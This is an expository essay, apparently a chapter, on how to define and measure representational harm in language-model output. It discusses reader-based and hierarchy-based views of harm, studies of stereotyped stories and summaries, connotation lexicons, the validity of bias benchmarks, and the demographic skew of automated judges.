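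Corvi and colleagues also distinguish first-order effects, which occur when the model produces the text, from second-order effects, which occur later. The manager's rejection of the applicant is second-order. A change in someone's beliefs or feelings can be either. But they count entrenchment itself as first-order, which implies that a text can do harm before anyone has reacted to it.

### Whether harm needs an affected reader

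Chien and Danks define representational harm by changes in people's minds. An output has to alter somebody's beliefs, attention, feelings or the like in a way that could leave a person worse off. The argument for this view runs roughly as follows:

1. To harm people is to make them worse off.
2. A text can make people worse off only by changing what somebody thinks, feels or does.
3. A text that affects no reader changes none of these things.
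4. A connotation therefore harms only if it affects some reader.

"Affected" is much broader than "offended" here. The manager is an affected reader even if he enjoys the remark about computers and then forgets it, and the person harmed is the applicant he rejects.

The view's main attraction is that it requires evidence of cause and effect. Chien and Danks complain that other definitions associate a model's output with a social problem without specifying whether the output contributes to the problem or only reflects it. They add that an unflattering association can be useful. A model that rates less educated people as worse credit risks may describe the economy correctly, and a government could use that description to decide who needs support.

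The rival view starts from groups rather than readers:

1. Some groups have an unjustly low standing in society.
2. That standing consists partly in how words and images habitually portray them.
3. Each new text that portrays such a group as inferior helps to keep the habit going.
4. Helping to keep a group's standing unjustly low harms its members, whether or not they notice.
5. Such a text is therefore already a harm, whatever any reader feels.

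Writing about software that labels photographs, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) hold in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that representational harms concern a group's standing and so affect all its members, rather than specific individuals. In one of their examples, the software labels a religious group's wedding clothes "costume", which trivialises a tradition even if the couple in the photograph never see the label. Havens, Terras and colleagues (2020), in *Situated Data, Situated Systems*, likewise argue that biased language systems harm people whether or not those people realise it.

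This view is hard to dismiss because people get used to contempt. Some of the AAE speakers in Basoah's study thought the AAE chatbot spoke improper English. They might see nothing wrong with an assistant that treated Standard American English as the only correct kind. If harm required hurt feelings, a hierarchy would do less harm the more the people at the bottom believed they belonged there.

Chien and Danks can reply that they count beliefs as well as feelings, so a text that lowers a speaker's opinion of her own dialect harms her even if she agrees with it. But if her opinion is already as low as it can go, another such text can't lower it further. They would have to argue that her opinion would recover if such texts stopped appearing, which is plausible but concerns the combined effect of thousands of texts rather than the effect of any one.

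Text that nobody reads is a hard case for the hierarchy view. Suppose a developer has a model write a million stories, thousands of which demean old people, and then deletes the file unopened. If entrenchment happens when the model produces the text, the harm is done, but it is hard to say how any old person is worse off. One reply is that the same model will write such stories for customers, but that makes the file good evidence of a danger rather than a harm. Another is that a developer might train a second model on such a file. The stories would then have consequences, but they would reach people only when someone reads or relies on the second model's output.

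Supporters of the hierarchy view also tend to rely on readers when they explain how the harm occurs. Katzman and colleagues write that a system's outputs can change what people believe about a group, and thus the group's standing. Corvi and colleagues deny that language models have intentions, so they locate the meaning of generated text in how human hearers take it. On that account, a story nobody reads has no hearer to make it demeaning. They could reply that conventions determine how hearers would take it. That reply works well for a sentence that calls old people babies, because nearly everyone who knows English would hear the insult, but not for "fa sho" in a chatbot's answer, which some AAE speakers heard as friendly and others as insulting. Researchers need readers to find out what text like this suggests, even if they think the resulting harm does not depend on anyone's feelings.

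The affected-reader view has trouble with texts that many people resent but that subordinate nobody. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021) quotes a definition on which representational harm occurs when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", yet one of its own examples links lawyers with dishonesty. Plenty of lawyers are tired of hearing this, but the profession remains well paid and influential. Corvi and colleagues would allow a developer to give such cases lower priority than contempt based on race, gender or age, because people usually choose to join such groups and have not been systematically excluded for belonging to them. The affected-reader view implies that the annoyed lawyer is harmed, which isn't absurd as long as the harm is small. This may even be an advantage of the view, since a theory about hierarchies leaves out the harm to a lawyer who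 is seriously distressed.

The two views are easier to reconcile if entrenchment means the combined effect of many texts on many readers over time. Researchers could then use the idea of hierarchy to identify which texts to worry about, and changes in readers would show that the worry was justified. Corvi and colleagues would have to give up the claim that entrenchment is complete once the model has generated the text, but they could keep their definitions.

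### Whom stereotyping errors hurt

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, tested whether mistakes in photo searches changed people's beliefs and whether they hurt people's feelings. The method would also suit generated text. They first asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects were stereotypically linked to women or men. An object counted only if more than half of those asked about it agreed, and only 13 objects qualified. Nobody linked keyboards to either sex, although earlier researchers, relying on their own intuitions about what a keyboard connotes, had treated mistakes about keyboards as a sign of gender stereotyping.

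In the main experiment, 600 people searched a page of photographs for a particular picture. Depending on the group, the page wrongly presented women as pictured with an oven (which fits a stereotype), presented men that way (which violates it), or made a neutral error, such as presenting women as pictured with a bowl. The researchers then measured participants' beliefs about women and men, their attitudes towards them, and how they labelled new pictures, and found no statistically significant differences. This does not rule out long-term harm, because one page of search results adds little to a lifetime of hearing about women and kitchens.

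A further 100 people rated how personally harmful they found various errors, on a scale from 0 to 9. On average, women rated errors that fitted a stereotype 1.06 points higher than neutral errors, while men's ratings differed by only 0.18 points, which could easily be chance. These ratings measure perceived harm, and it is unknown whether the errors would also change how anyone treats women.

The last experiment, with 300 people and a wider range of objects, gave a more complicated result. Women were 0.25 points more upset by errors that fitted stereotypes, but men were 0.34 points more upset by errors that violated them. Much of this came from wearable items, such as lipstick. The published coefficients imply that, for these items, men rated the violations about 0.97 points more harmful than the errors that fitted the stereotype, and women rated them about 0.2 points more harmful.

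Wang and colleagues suggest that the men may have felt their masculinity was under threat, or that the reaction reflects hostility to transgender people. If so, they argue, designers should give these complaints less weight. But their experiment measured neither motive, and a threat to one's own masculinity would not explain why women leaned the same way. People may also have seen lipstick on a man as a more glaring mistake.

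Reducing one kind of error can increase another. Katzman and colleagues point out that photo software can avoid treating gender as something visible by dropping labels such as "woman", but it will then describe a suffragist march as people walking down a street, which erases the reason for the march. They think the right choice depends on the use. A social media company might remove a label that could demean someone, while the makers of software that describes pictures to blind people might decide that leaving groups out is worse.

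### Stereotypes in generated stories

For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 very short stories from five models available in 2023, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. The prompts described Americans at school, at work and in relationships without mentioning race or gender. Some prompts had a powerful and a less powerful character, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. The researchers estimated the characters' race from their first names, using records of how people with each name identify their own race.

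In stories without a difference in power, 71 to 84 percent of characters were White, depending on the model and the setting. Characters from minority groups were scarce in those stories but common in the weaker roles of stories with a power difference.

| Name in the school stories | No difference in power | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
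| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |

Shieh and colleagues report that one model was over 1,300 times as likely to make a Latino boy the struggling student as to make him the star. Ratios that large arise when a group hardly ever appears as the star, so a few more such stories could change them greatly. The counts for Maria do not have this weakness. If a developer responded by taking Maria out of the stories about struggling students, she would nearly disappear from the school stories, which Shieh and colleagues would count as a harm of omission.

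In the 75,000 stories generated from the mentoring prompts for school subjects, a struggling Maria appears about once in every six stories and a star called Maria about once in 200. A child who asks for one story can't see this pattern, but a teacher who reads a class's worth every week might start to notice it, or might absorb the association without noticing. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework deals with individual outputs and would need adapting to cover distributions like this one.

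Some stories carry a connotation on their own. In one by Claude 2.0, John is the star of his Spanish class and tutors Maria, who recently moved from Mexico and has trouble reading and writing her native language. In another, by PaLM 2, an Indian employee named Priya is "grateful" to the American who trains her. Shieh and colleagues note that gratitude is pleasant in itself but fits a stereotype of Asian women as good followers, particularly since Priya is never in charge.

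These are Shieh and colleagues' own readings, and at least one seems strained. They say the story describes Maria with terms associated with low intelligence, such as "slow", but the story's words are "Slowly, Maria gained confidence", which describes her progress rather than her mind. Other readers might still hear a slight in it, but the team did not ask members of the public what the stories suggested to them or how they felt afterwards. Two of the researchers coded the stories themselves.

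Shieh and colleagues infer harm to readers from earlier psychology, mainly from research on stereotype threat. This is the theory that people perform worse when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group, because the worry takes up attention they need for the task. In the original 1995 experiments, Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson adjusted for students' earlier test scores and found that Black students did worse on a difficult verbal test when told it measured ability.

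Many experiments have since reported similar effects, but the evidence is disputed. In 2015, Paulette Flore and Jelte Wicherts combined studies of girls in subjects such as mathematics and found signs that journals had published studies that found the effect more readily than studies that did not, which would make it look larger than it is. In 2018, Flore, Joris Mulder and Wicherts tested about 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students under a plan registered in advance and found no overall effect on girls' mathematics scores. Even a reliable effect on exams would be weak evidence about fiction, because someone reading about a struggling Maria is not taking a test and may not identify with her. Shieh and colleagues argue that a cue can affect readers who don't notice it, and may even affect them more, but experiments on unnoticed cues have also had replication problems.

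Havens and colleagues describe a more direct example of wording that affects readers, a 2015 questionnaire study by Vainapel and colleagues. Women rated their own motivation lower when the questions used "he" for everyone than when they used "he or she". Men's ratings did not change. Havens and colleagues see this as evidence that masculine wording restricts women's identity. But the women may have felt that questions about "he" applied less to them, in which case the wording changed their answers but not their motivation.

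There is much stronger evidence that generated text can change opinions when it argues for something. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, conversations with language models shifted participants' political views. Those models were trying to persuade, mainly with claims that people could recognise and dispute. A story in which Priya is grateful makes no such claim, so its influence could be weaker, or harder to resist because readers have nothing to dispute. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to read several weeks of stories with either the usual or a reversed distribution of names, and then measuring what they expect of a new classmate called Maria.

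### Whether every complaint would be decisive

If harm depends on what happens to readers, as Chien and Danks argue, critics can object that every reader gets a veto, since almost any text will upset someone. If each of a thousand readers independently had a 1 percent chance of being hurt by a text, the chance that none would be hurt would be about 1 in 23,000. A developer who had to avoid all harm could publish almost nothing. Removing the lipstick errors that upset men would also not help the women upset by oven errors.

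For Chien and Danks, harm is a change that could leave someone worse off. They treat a complaint only as evidence of harm, whereas the objection treats it as proof. The manager who laughs at the remark about computers will not complain, although someone may lose a job because of his reaction. Another reader may complain about a text on principle without being affected by it. Chien and Danks also reject the objection's assumption that harm is sufficient grounds for removal, because other considerations can outweigh it.

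Chien and Danks also argue that a loss should be judged against what people are entitled to, which they call the moral baseline, rather than what people have now. If a model asked to describe a computer scientist always describes a man, boys get slightly more encouragement than girls. More varied answers would take away some of that advantage. Chien and Danks allow that this loss may count as a harm to the boys, but they consider it permissible because the boys were never entitled to the advantage. Someone still has to decide what the baseline is, and people who disagree about gender will often disagree about that too.

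Wang and colleagues would discount complaints that come from prejudice. This approach is riskier because it requires knowing why people are upset. Their explanation of the men's reaction was a reasonable guess, but a company that relied on such guesses could dismiss almost anyone's complaint. Asking people for their reasons would help. When Wang and colleagues did this in an earlier part of the study, participants gave reasons for linking cats with women that ranged from the "cat lady" stereotype to the belief that women like cats more than dogs. A designer might want to act on one of these reasons and ignore the other.

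The number of complaints about a text is also a poor measure of how much harm it does. Chien and Danks point out that a text might make each of many readers slightly less likely to apply for a job, too little for any of them to notice, and still reduce the number of applicants from their group. Such a text could produce no complaints. Another text might badly discourage one person without noticeably changing the group's average, and could produce only one complaint.

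Someone who judges harm by social hierarchies alone, and not by how readers respond, still has to decide which hierarchies are unjust and which texts support them. They may be as mistaken about a text's connotations as the researchers who thought that keyboards suggested men.

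## Measuring what generated text connotes

Asking 80 people what everyday objects connoted was enough to correct the mistake about keyboards. Language models produce too much text for a panel to read, so researchers usually collect human judgements once and use them to build a tool that scores new text automatically. This approach assumes that every later reader would judge the text as the original participants did.

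### Sentiment and regard

The simplest tools score sentiment. VADER, which C. J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert released in 2014, uses a list of about 7,500 words and symbols that ten online raters scored from −4 (most negative) to +4 (most positive). The software adds up the scores of the listed words in a sentence, with adjustments for features such as negation and capital letters. A sentence with no listed words is scored as neutral.

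In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) ran "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" through two popular sentiment analysers, and both classified it as neutral. The sentence has no words of praise or complaint, and its bad connotation comes from what people think of pimps. The researchers therefore proposed measuring regard, the esteem that a text creates for the person or group it describes. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard, while the reverse is true of "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone".

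To measure regard in generated text, the researchers had language models complete sentences. Five sentence beginnings prompted descriptions of reputation, such as "The woman was known for", and five prompted occupations, such as "The gay person worked as". The groups were women, men, and Black, White, gay and straight people. Three annotators then labelled 360 completions for sentiment and regard, mainly as positive, negative or neutral. The two sets of labels correlated at 0.95 for reputations but only 0.70 for occupations, where regard depends on the standing of the job. Scores from VADER, an automatic sentiment analyser, correlated with regard at 0.69 for reputations and 0.54 for occupations.

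Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to 500 GPT-2 completions for each group and type of beginning. Completions about Black and gay people were more often negative than those about White and straight people. Descriptions of reputation were more negative for men than for women, while descriptions of occupation were more negative for women and frequently included "prostitute". These results are dated because GPT-2 had no preference training. The classifier was also right only about 79 percent of the time on a test of just 30 sentences, which leaves a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

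The annotators saw "XYZ" in place of any mention of the group, so that their attitudes to the group would not affect their labels. This also hid information that social meaning depends on. An annotator who reads that XYZ was grateful will probably label the sentence positive, but replacing Priya's name with "XYZ" would hide the stereotype that Shieh and colleagues saw in her gratitude.

### Connotation frames and lexicons

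A verb can suggest different things about different people in a sentence. *Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) records these suggestions as labels, each positive, negative or neutral. Its main example is "x violated y".

| Part of the frame | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's view of x | Negative | The writer presents x as the antagonist |
| Writer's view of y | Positive | The writer presents y as a victim |
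| Feelings between x and y | Negative | y probably dislikes x |
| Effect on y | Negative | Something bad happened to y |
| Value of y | Positive | It makes no sense to violate something worthless |
| Mental state of y | Negative | y is probably distressed |

The full frame also covers the effect on x, x's value and x's mental state, which makes nine parts in total. Some labels, such as the bad effect on y, are close to denotation. The value label is further from denotation, since a journalist who writes that a company violated an agreement treats the agreement as worth keeping without claiming that it is.

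Rashkin and colleagues collected labels for 1,000 verbs common in the *New York Times*. Annotators had found it hard to judge a verb alone, so the researchers put each one into five three-word sentences and had three people judge each sentence. They then combined the 15 judgements for each verb into one frame.

Maarten Sap and others added power and agency to connotation frames in 2017. Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Contextual Affective Analysis*, illustrate the difference between the two with "She amuses him". The verb suggests that she has high agency, because she is acting, but that he has more power. They applied the extended frames to 27,602 online articles mentioning #MeToo. The articles were generally sympathetic to women who reported harassment but often gave them little power or agency, a pattern that a sentiment score would not show.

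Field and colleagues point out that using a single frame for each verb is crude. Annotators thought the writer viewed the subject positively in "The hero deserves appellation" and negatively in "The boy deserves punishment". Field and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to judge each verb in its sentence, but this raised the score for the writer's view of the subject only from 51 to 53 on a 100-point measure of accuracy.

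Nouns and adjectives have connotations too. In an example from Allaway and McKeown (2020), adding "selfish" to "the people opposed gun control" turns a report into an attack. *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations*, their paper, presents a lexicon that labels words for six aspects of connotation: social value, politeness, impact, tangibility, sentiment and associated emotions. For example, "relentless" has negative social value in the lexicon, while "persistent" has positive social value.

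Allaway and McKeown used rules to derive their labels from older word lists. For example, "attorney" counts as socially valuable because a list from the 1960s connects it with authority. People who associate lawyers with dishonesty might disagree. Connotations also change over time. Field and colleagues note that "lean" used to suggest weakness and now suggests fitness.

To check the lexicon, nine language-technology researchers at Columbia University labelled 350 words for four of the aspects. Their majority label matched the lexicon 64 percent of the time, and most mismatches were between neutral and a non-neutral label. Even these colleagues agreed only modestly about politeness, with a kappa of 0.38.

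Rashkin and colleagues assumed that readers would come to share the writer's view of a verb's subject and object. In a footnote, they accept that readers will differ and explain that they want the most likely view of a general audience. This works well when nearly everyone shares the same values, but a reader who thinks a law is unjust may admire the person who violated it.

The assumption that annotators understand words as the audience does is harder to defend when the audience speaks another language. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, used connotation frames to compare how 20 language editions of Wikipedia describe 158 wars. They translated the articles into English first, so a Japanese article's score depends on which English verb the translation software produced and how English-speaking annotators understood it. As a test, they had native speakers of English,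 Arabic, Japanese and Chinese each judge 50 subject-verb-object combinations. Agreement on power and agency was similar across the four languages, but agreement on sentiment was less consistent. Perhaps readers can tell who dominates whom from the literal content, while their sympathies depend more on their own background.

### How an average hides two readings

Whole sentences give annotators more information than single verbs. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026), annotators rated what social media posts suggest about a person or group. The ratings follow a theory from social psychology that people judge others mainly by warmth, meaning good intentions, and competence, the ability to act on them. Ayesh and colleagues divided warmth into trust and sociability. The dataset has 1,633 pairs, each matching a post with a target such as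 Donald Trump, women or religious people. Between four and seven annotators rated each pair on each dimension from −3 to +3.

One post suggested that Trump would be the "American" Hitler. The combined ratings were −3 for trust and +2 for competence. The competence rating was positive because the instructions counted power as competence, even in a villain. Agreement among raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and 0.30 for competence. It was lower for social groups than for Trump and Hillary Clinton.

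Ayesh and colleagues asked 210 annotators to rate the attitude that each post's author seemed to express and to set aside their own views. Of these annotators, 73.6 percent were White, 47.2 percent were born in the United States and 38.9 percent in the United Kingdom. Their ratings are a sensible way to find out what writers mean, but they don't measure what a post suggests to the person reading it. A woman who felt belittled by a post could mention it only in an optional comment box.

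The researchers sorted the ratings into low, neutral and high by majority vote, counting ties between low and high as neutral. This produced only 352 neutral labels across the three dimensions, of which 251, or about 71 percent, came from evenly split ratings.

An average can obscure differences between readers' ratings. In an invented example, four readers from each of two groups rate the warmth of three chatbot answers on the same scale. The spread is the typical distance between a reader's rating and their group's average.

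| Answer | Group A | Group B | Average of all eight | Group averages | Spread within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3, +2, +2, +1 | −3, −2, −2, −1 | 0 | +2 and −2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +2, +2, −2, −2 | +2, +2, −2, −2 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2.0 |

All three answers have a neutral average. The groups disagree about answer 1, everyone is indifferent to answer 2, and people within each group disagree about answer 3. A lexicon built from these averages would give all three the same label. A developer who wanted to avoid coldness would therefore have no reason to re-examine answer 1, even though everyone in group B found it cold.

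Even the neutral average for answer 1 depends on having equal numbers of annotators from each group. If 74 percent of the annotators came from group A, the average would be almost +1, which Ayesh and colleagues would label "high". The instrument would then reproduce group A's reading in a weaker form.

The 251 ties may have nothing to do with social background, and the dataset is too small to settle this for individual sentences. Only 16 annotators were Black. If the researchers had assigned annotators at random, about 62 percent of the pairs with six ratings would have none from a Black annotator. Ayesh and colleagues have released the individual ratings, so others can still look for patterns across many posts.

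### Comparing how models describe different groups

Some researchers look for stereotypes in how abstractly a text describes someone. In psychological studies, people use more abstract language for behaviour that fits a stereotype. They might say a German who arrives on time "is punctual", which sounds like a permanent trait, but one who arrives late "missed the bus", which is a single event.

Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, tested whether language models do the same, and whether giving them a persona in the prompt, such as a conservative or a member of Generation Z, matters. They asked six models to write short texts about people who fitted a stereotype (a German who is always on time), contradicted it (a German who is not) or had a random trait (a German who hates mice). Each model wrote as a plain assistant and as 11 personas. The researchers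 scored concreteness using published word ratings from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete), scored how specific the words were, and counted negations.

The type of trait made almost no difference to concreteness. For Llama 3.1 8B as a plain assistant, the average was 3.00 for stereotypical traits, 3.03 for contradicted ones and 3.04 for random ones. Averages ranged from 2.94 to 2.98 with political personas and from 3.09 to 3.14 with generational personas. Reddit users' comments about stereotypes that were true of them averaged 3.35.

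Sommerauer and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the models describe people in a stereotyped way whatever the trait or persona. The psychological theory predicts a difference between descriptions of expected and unexpected behaviour, but they found hardly any. The models may write in an abstract style about everybody. The Reddit comments are also not a fair baseline, since people were writing about themselves. The word ratings cannot show whether any reader would find the generated texts stereotyped.

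In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had a better baseline for studying summaries, because they could compare the wording of each summary with that of its own interview and look for changes the model had introduced. In the interviews, 154 Black and White Americans described the chapters of their lives, and three small open models summarised each interview five times. The researchers then repeated the task with an added sentence stating the interviewee's race and gender. Since the interview stayed the same, a consistent change in the themes must come from that sentence.

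Subbiah and colleagues measured how close the words in the summaries were to vocabularies of warmth and competence. The summaries raised competence most for White men and made Black men seem warmer. When the prompt identified an interviewee as a Black man, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or growth among his core values. The agreement across models matters because the researchers compared 20 themes for four groups and three models, and about 12 of those 240 comparisons would pass a 5 percent significance threshold by chance. They acknowledge that many of the differences are small and that some of the models may still be good enough to use.

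Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries, they rated Black interviewees' apparent competence at 2.79 out of 4 and White interviewees' at 3.67. They found racial stereotypes in about a fifth of its summaries of Black interviewees and in none of the others. One model's summary attributed "hatred for white people" to a Black interviewee who had described having few positive interactions with them.

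The experts rated Llama 3.1 8B's summaries as less warm for Black interviewees than for White ones, although the automatic vocabulary measure had shown increased warmth for Black men. The experts' averages are uncertain because they cover only four people of each race. The two methods also measure different things. A summary full of words like "family" and "faith" could score high on warm vocabulary while describing a father's murder in a flat, clinical tone.

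### Whether bias benchmarks measure bias

A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee validity, and neither does getting the same result twice. *BiAxisBias* (2026) says that validity concerns the interpretation of a score, not merely its repeatability.

Many developers assess bias with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items for comparing models. StereoSet, for example, includes the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with the options "soft", "determined" and the meaningless "fish". A model that often assigns higher probability to words like "soft" than to words like "determined" gets a high stereotype score. CrowS-Pairs has pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and the score depends on how often the model assigns the more stereotypical sentence a higher probability.

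*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Su Lin Blodgett and others, 2021) examined four such benchmarks, including these two. It found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear account of what counted as a stereotype or why it was harmful. Some items stated facts rather than stereotypes, and some pairs differed in more than the group or trait under test. For an invented pair, a model might assign a higher probability to "Norwegians eat a lot of salmon" than to "Norwegians eat a lot of beef". That preference could reflect knowledge of Norwegian cooking, and it doesn't clearly demean anyone. Counting it as bias would raise the score without making it more informative.

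In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by comparing how they rank 53 models. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank models similarly, and each should agree less with benchmarks that measure something else. Among safety benchmarks, those that supposedly measured the same concept often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues point out that two benchmarks can define a concept differently and both be reasonable, so weak agreement does not necessarily mean that either is broken.

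More troublingly, Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering benchmark for bias, resembled rankings from reasoning benchmarks more than rankings from other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab by phone, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. In one version the passage gives no clue, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, and in another the passage contains the answer. A model can therefore get full marks by reading carefully. Yet accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. The finding does not cover BBQ's separate score for whether wrong answers lean towards the stereotype.

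*Contextual StereoSet* (2026) reports that models' choices also shift when the stereotype stays fixed but the context around it changes. The paper claims to measure only this sensitivity, not "true bias" or harm. In all of these benchmarks, the model chooses among answers or sentences that people prepared in advance, so the scores don't show how readers would interpret text that the model writes itself.

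### What a reader-aware evaluation would report

To test generated text directly, evaluators would show the same answers to readers from several groups and ask what each answer suggests to them, separately from what its author seems to mean and whether it upset or disadvantaged anyone. They would publish each group's average with the number of readers and the margin of error. They would also have to publish the spread within each group, because even an average for AAE speakers alone would combine the views of the two participants who disagreed about Basoah's chatbot.

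This takes many more readers than most datasets have. In the bicycle experiment, individual ratings on a seven-point scale typically differed from the average by about 1.3 points. With that much variation, evaluators need about 52 readers from each group to measure the gap between two groups on a single text to within half a point. They could use this many on a small sample of texts and fewer on the rest. Averaging over many texts reliably shows a group's general tendency with fewer readers per text, but it can hide individual answers that the group interprets unusually negatively.

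Evaluators should also report which groups were missing from their readers and test writers. *AfriStereo* (2025) notes that existing stereotype benchmarks have concentrated on the Global North, so a model can score well on them without having been tested on African stereotypes. Breaking down the scores by group would not reveal this gap if none of the readers or test writers knew those stereotypes.

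Even a detailed description of the annotators can leave out the trait that matters most. Ayesh and colleagues report their annotators' gender, age, country of birth, languages, education and ethnicity, but not their religion or political affiliation, although the study's seven targets include religious people, atheists and three American politicians. So the data can't show whether believers and atheists understood the posts about religious people differently.

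## Whose reading automated judges reproduce

Few developers can have readers from every social group judge every answer, so developers leave most of the judging to software. A toxicity classifier may block a chatbot's answer before anyone sees it. A language model with grading instructions can mark thousands of answers overnight, and reward models score answers during preference training. These automated judges all learn from text or ratings that people produced, so where readers disagree, a judge's score will be closer to some readers' views than to others'.

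### Early evidence from toxicity classifiers

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues examined widely used collections of labelled tweets. Annotators had been unusually likely to label tweets as offensive if they had features of African American English (AAE). Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in AAE, or by Black authors, as other tweets. In an experiment, annotators labelled fewer AAE tweets as offensive when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect or the author's likely race.

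Many of the original annotators had probably mistaken ordinary words in an unfamiliar dialect for hostility, although some people in the experiment may simply have worried about seeming racist. A classifier that receives only the text, as Perspective API does when it scores reclaimed slurs, can't take the author into account.

In *NLPositionality* (2023), Sebastin Santy and colleagues went beyond dialect and compared labels from existing datasets and models, including GPT-4, with the judgements of 1,096 people from 87 countries. The participants judged 600 short texts, either for hate speech or for whether the behaviour described was socially acceptable. The labels matched the judgements of Western, White, college-educated and younger people most closely, and those of non-binary people and people whose first language wasn't English least closely.

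### Earth mover's distance

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight language models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters each, rate the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails on a five-point scale. The human ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 annotators came from POPQUORN and a similar collection of tweets.

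A model assigns a probability to each of the five answers. Occhipinti and colleagues compared these probabilities with the distribution of a group's answers, because an average can hide disagreement. Four men and four women rated one comment that contained swearing about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies.

| | Not offensive at all | Second option | Third option | Fourth option | Very offensive |
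|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the options are scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, both groups average 0.375. But the men all chose moderate answers, while the women's answers spanned the whole scale.

The earth mover's distance measures this difference as the least total movement needed to turn one set of ratings into the other, divided by the number of people in each set. To turn the men's ratings into the women's, two ratings have to move from the second option to the first, one step each. One of the two middle ratings can stay, and the other has to move two steps to "very offensive". That makes four steps for four people, so the distance is 1.0.

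The general formula uses the share of each group that chose a given option or a lower one:

distance = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

These shares are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the men and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 for the women. The differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which again add up to 1.0. The distance is largest, at 4, when everyone in one group picks the lowest option and everyone in the other picks the highest. Occhipinti and colleagues divide the distance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity score, which here is 0.75.

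The example illustrates the measure well but provides almost no evidence about gender. Randomly splitting these eight raters into two groups of four would give an average distance of 0.97 between the groups. With so few raters, a distance of 1.0 is about what chance would produce.

### What a judge does without instructions about the reader

With no demographic information in the prompt, the models' answers were generally closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Gender made almost no difference. The gap between White and Black annotators was largest in base models, which are trained only to predict text. Their similarity score was on average 0.089 higher for White annotators than for Black annotators. In instruction-tuned models, which are also trained to follow requests, the gap was 0.047, equivalent to moving about 19 percent of the ratings by one point on the five-point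 scale.

Group size may explain part of the gap. For many texts, a small group's ratings come from one or two people, and a model that spreads its probabilities over several answers will match one person's rating less well than the ratings of six people. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of annotators. The instruction-tuned models and most base models still matched White annotators better, though the gaps shrank.

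The pattern also depends on the task. On offensiveness, nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models were closer to White annotators than to Black ones, and nine were closest to people with no more than a high-school education. Occhipinti and colleagues' conclusion that every model favours White, college-educated annotators is therefore too strong. Their more modest point, that a judge without a demographic prompt is not a neutral stand-in for readers in general, is well supported.

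Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, but after instruction tuning, most were closest to the youngest.

### Telling the judge whom to imitate

One remedy is to tell the judge whose reading to reproduce. Occhipinti and colleagues added a line such as "you are White" or "you are 35 to 39 years old" to the prompt, sometimes combining two characteristics. This brought the readings of ten of the eleven base models closer to those of the groups named. Of the twelve instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse.

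Among instruction-tuned models, prompts to answer as a member of a demographic group improved the match with White annotators and men but worsened it with Black and Asian annotators and women. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074, and telling it to answer as a Black woman lowered its similarity to Black women by 0.087. On politeness, the prompts did not worsen the match with any of these groups. Larger models matched annotators better overall but gained no more from the prompts than smaller models did.

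To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared each group's deviation with how far the prompt moved the judges' average rating. If the judges rated text as the groups do, the two columns below would match. The judges are the instruction-tuned models, rating offensiveness from 0 to 1.

| Group named in the prompt | Group deviation among people | Change in the judges' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
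| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The judges exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators. They also produced a difference for women that hardly existed among the annotators, which fits a stereotype of women as easily offended. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the judges' ratings rose when they were prompted to answer as an Asian person.

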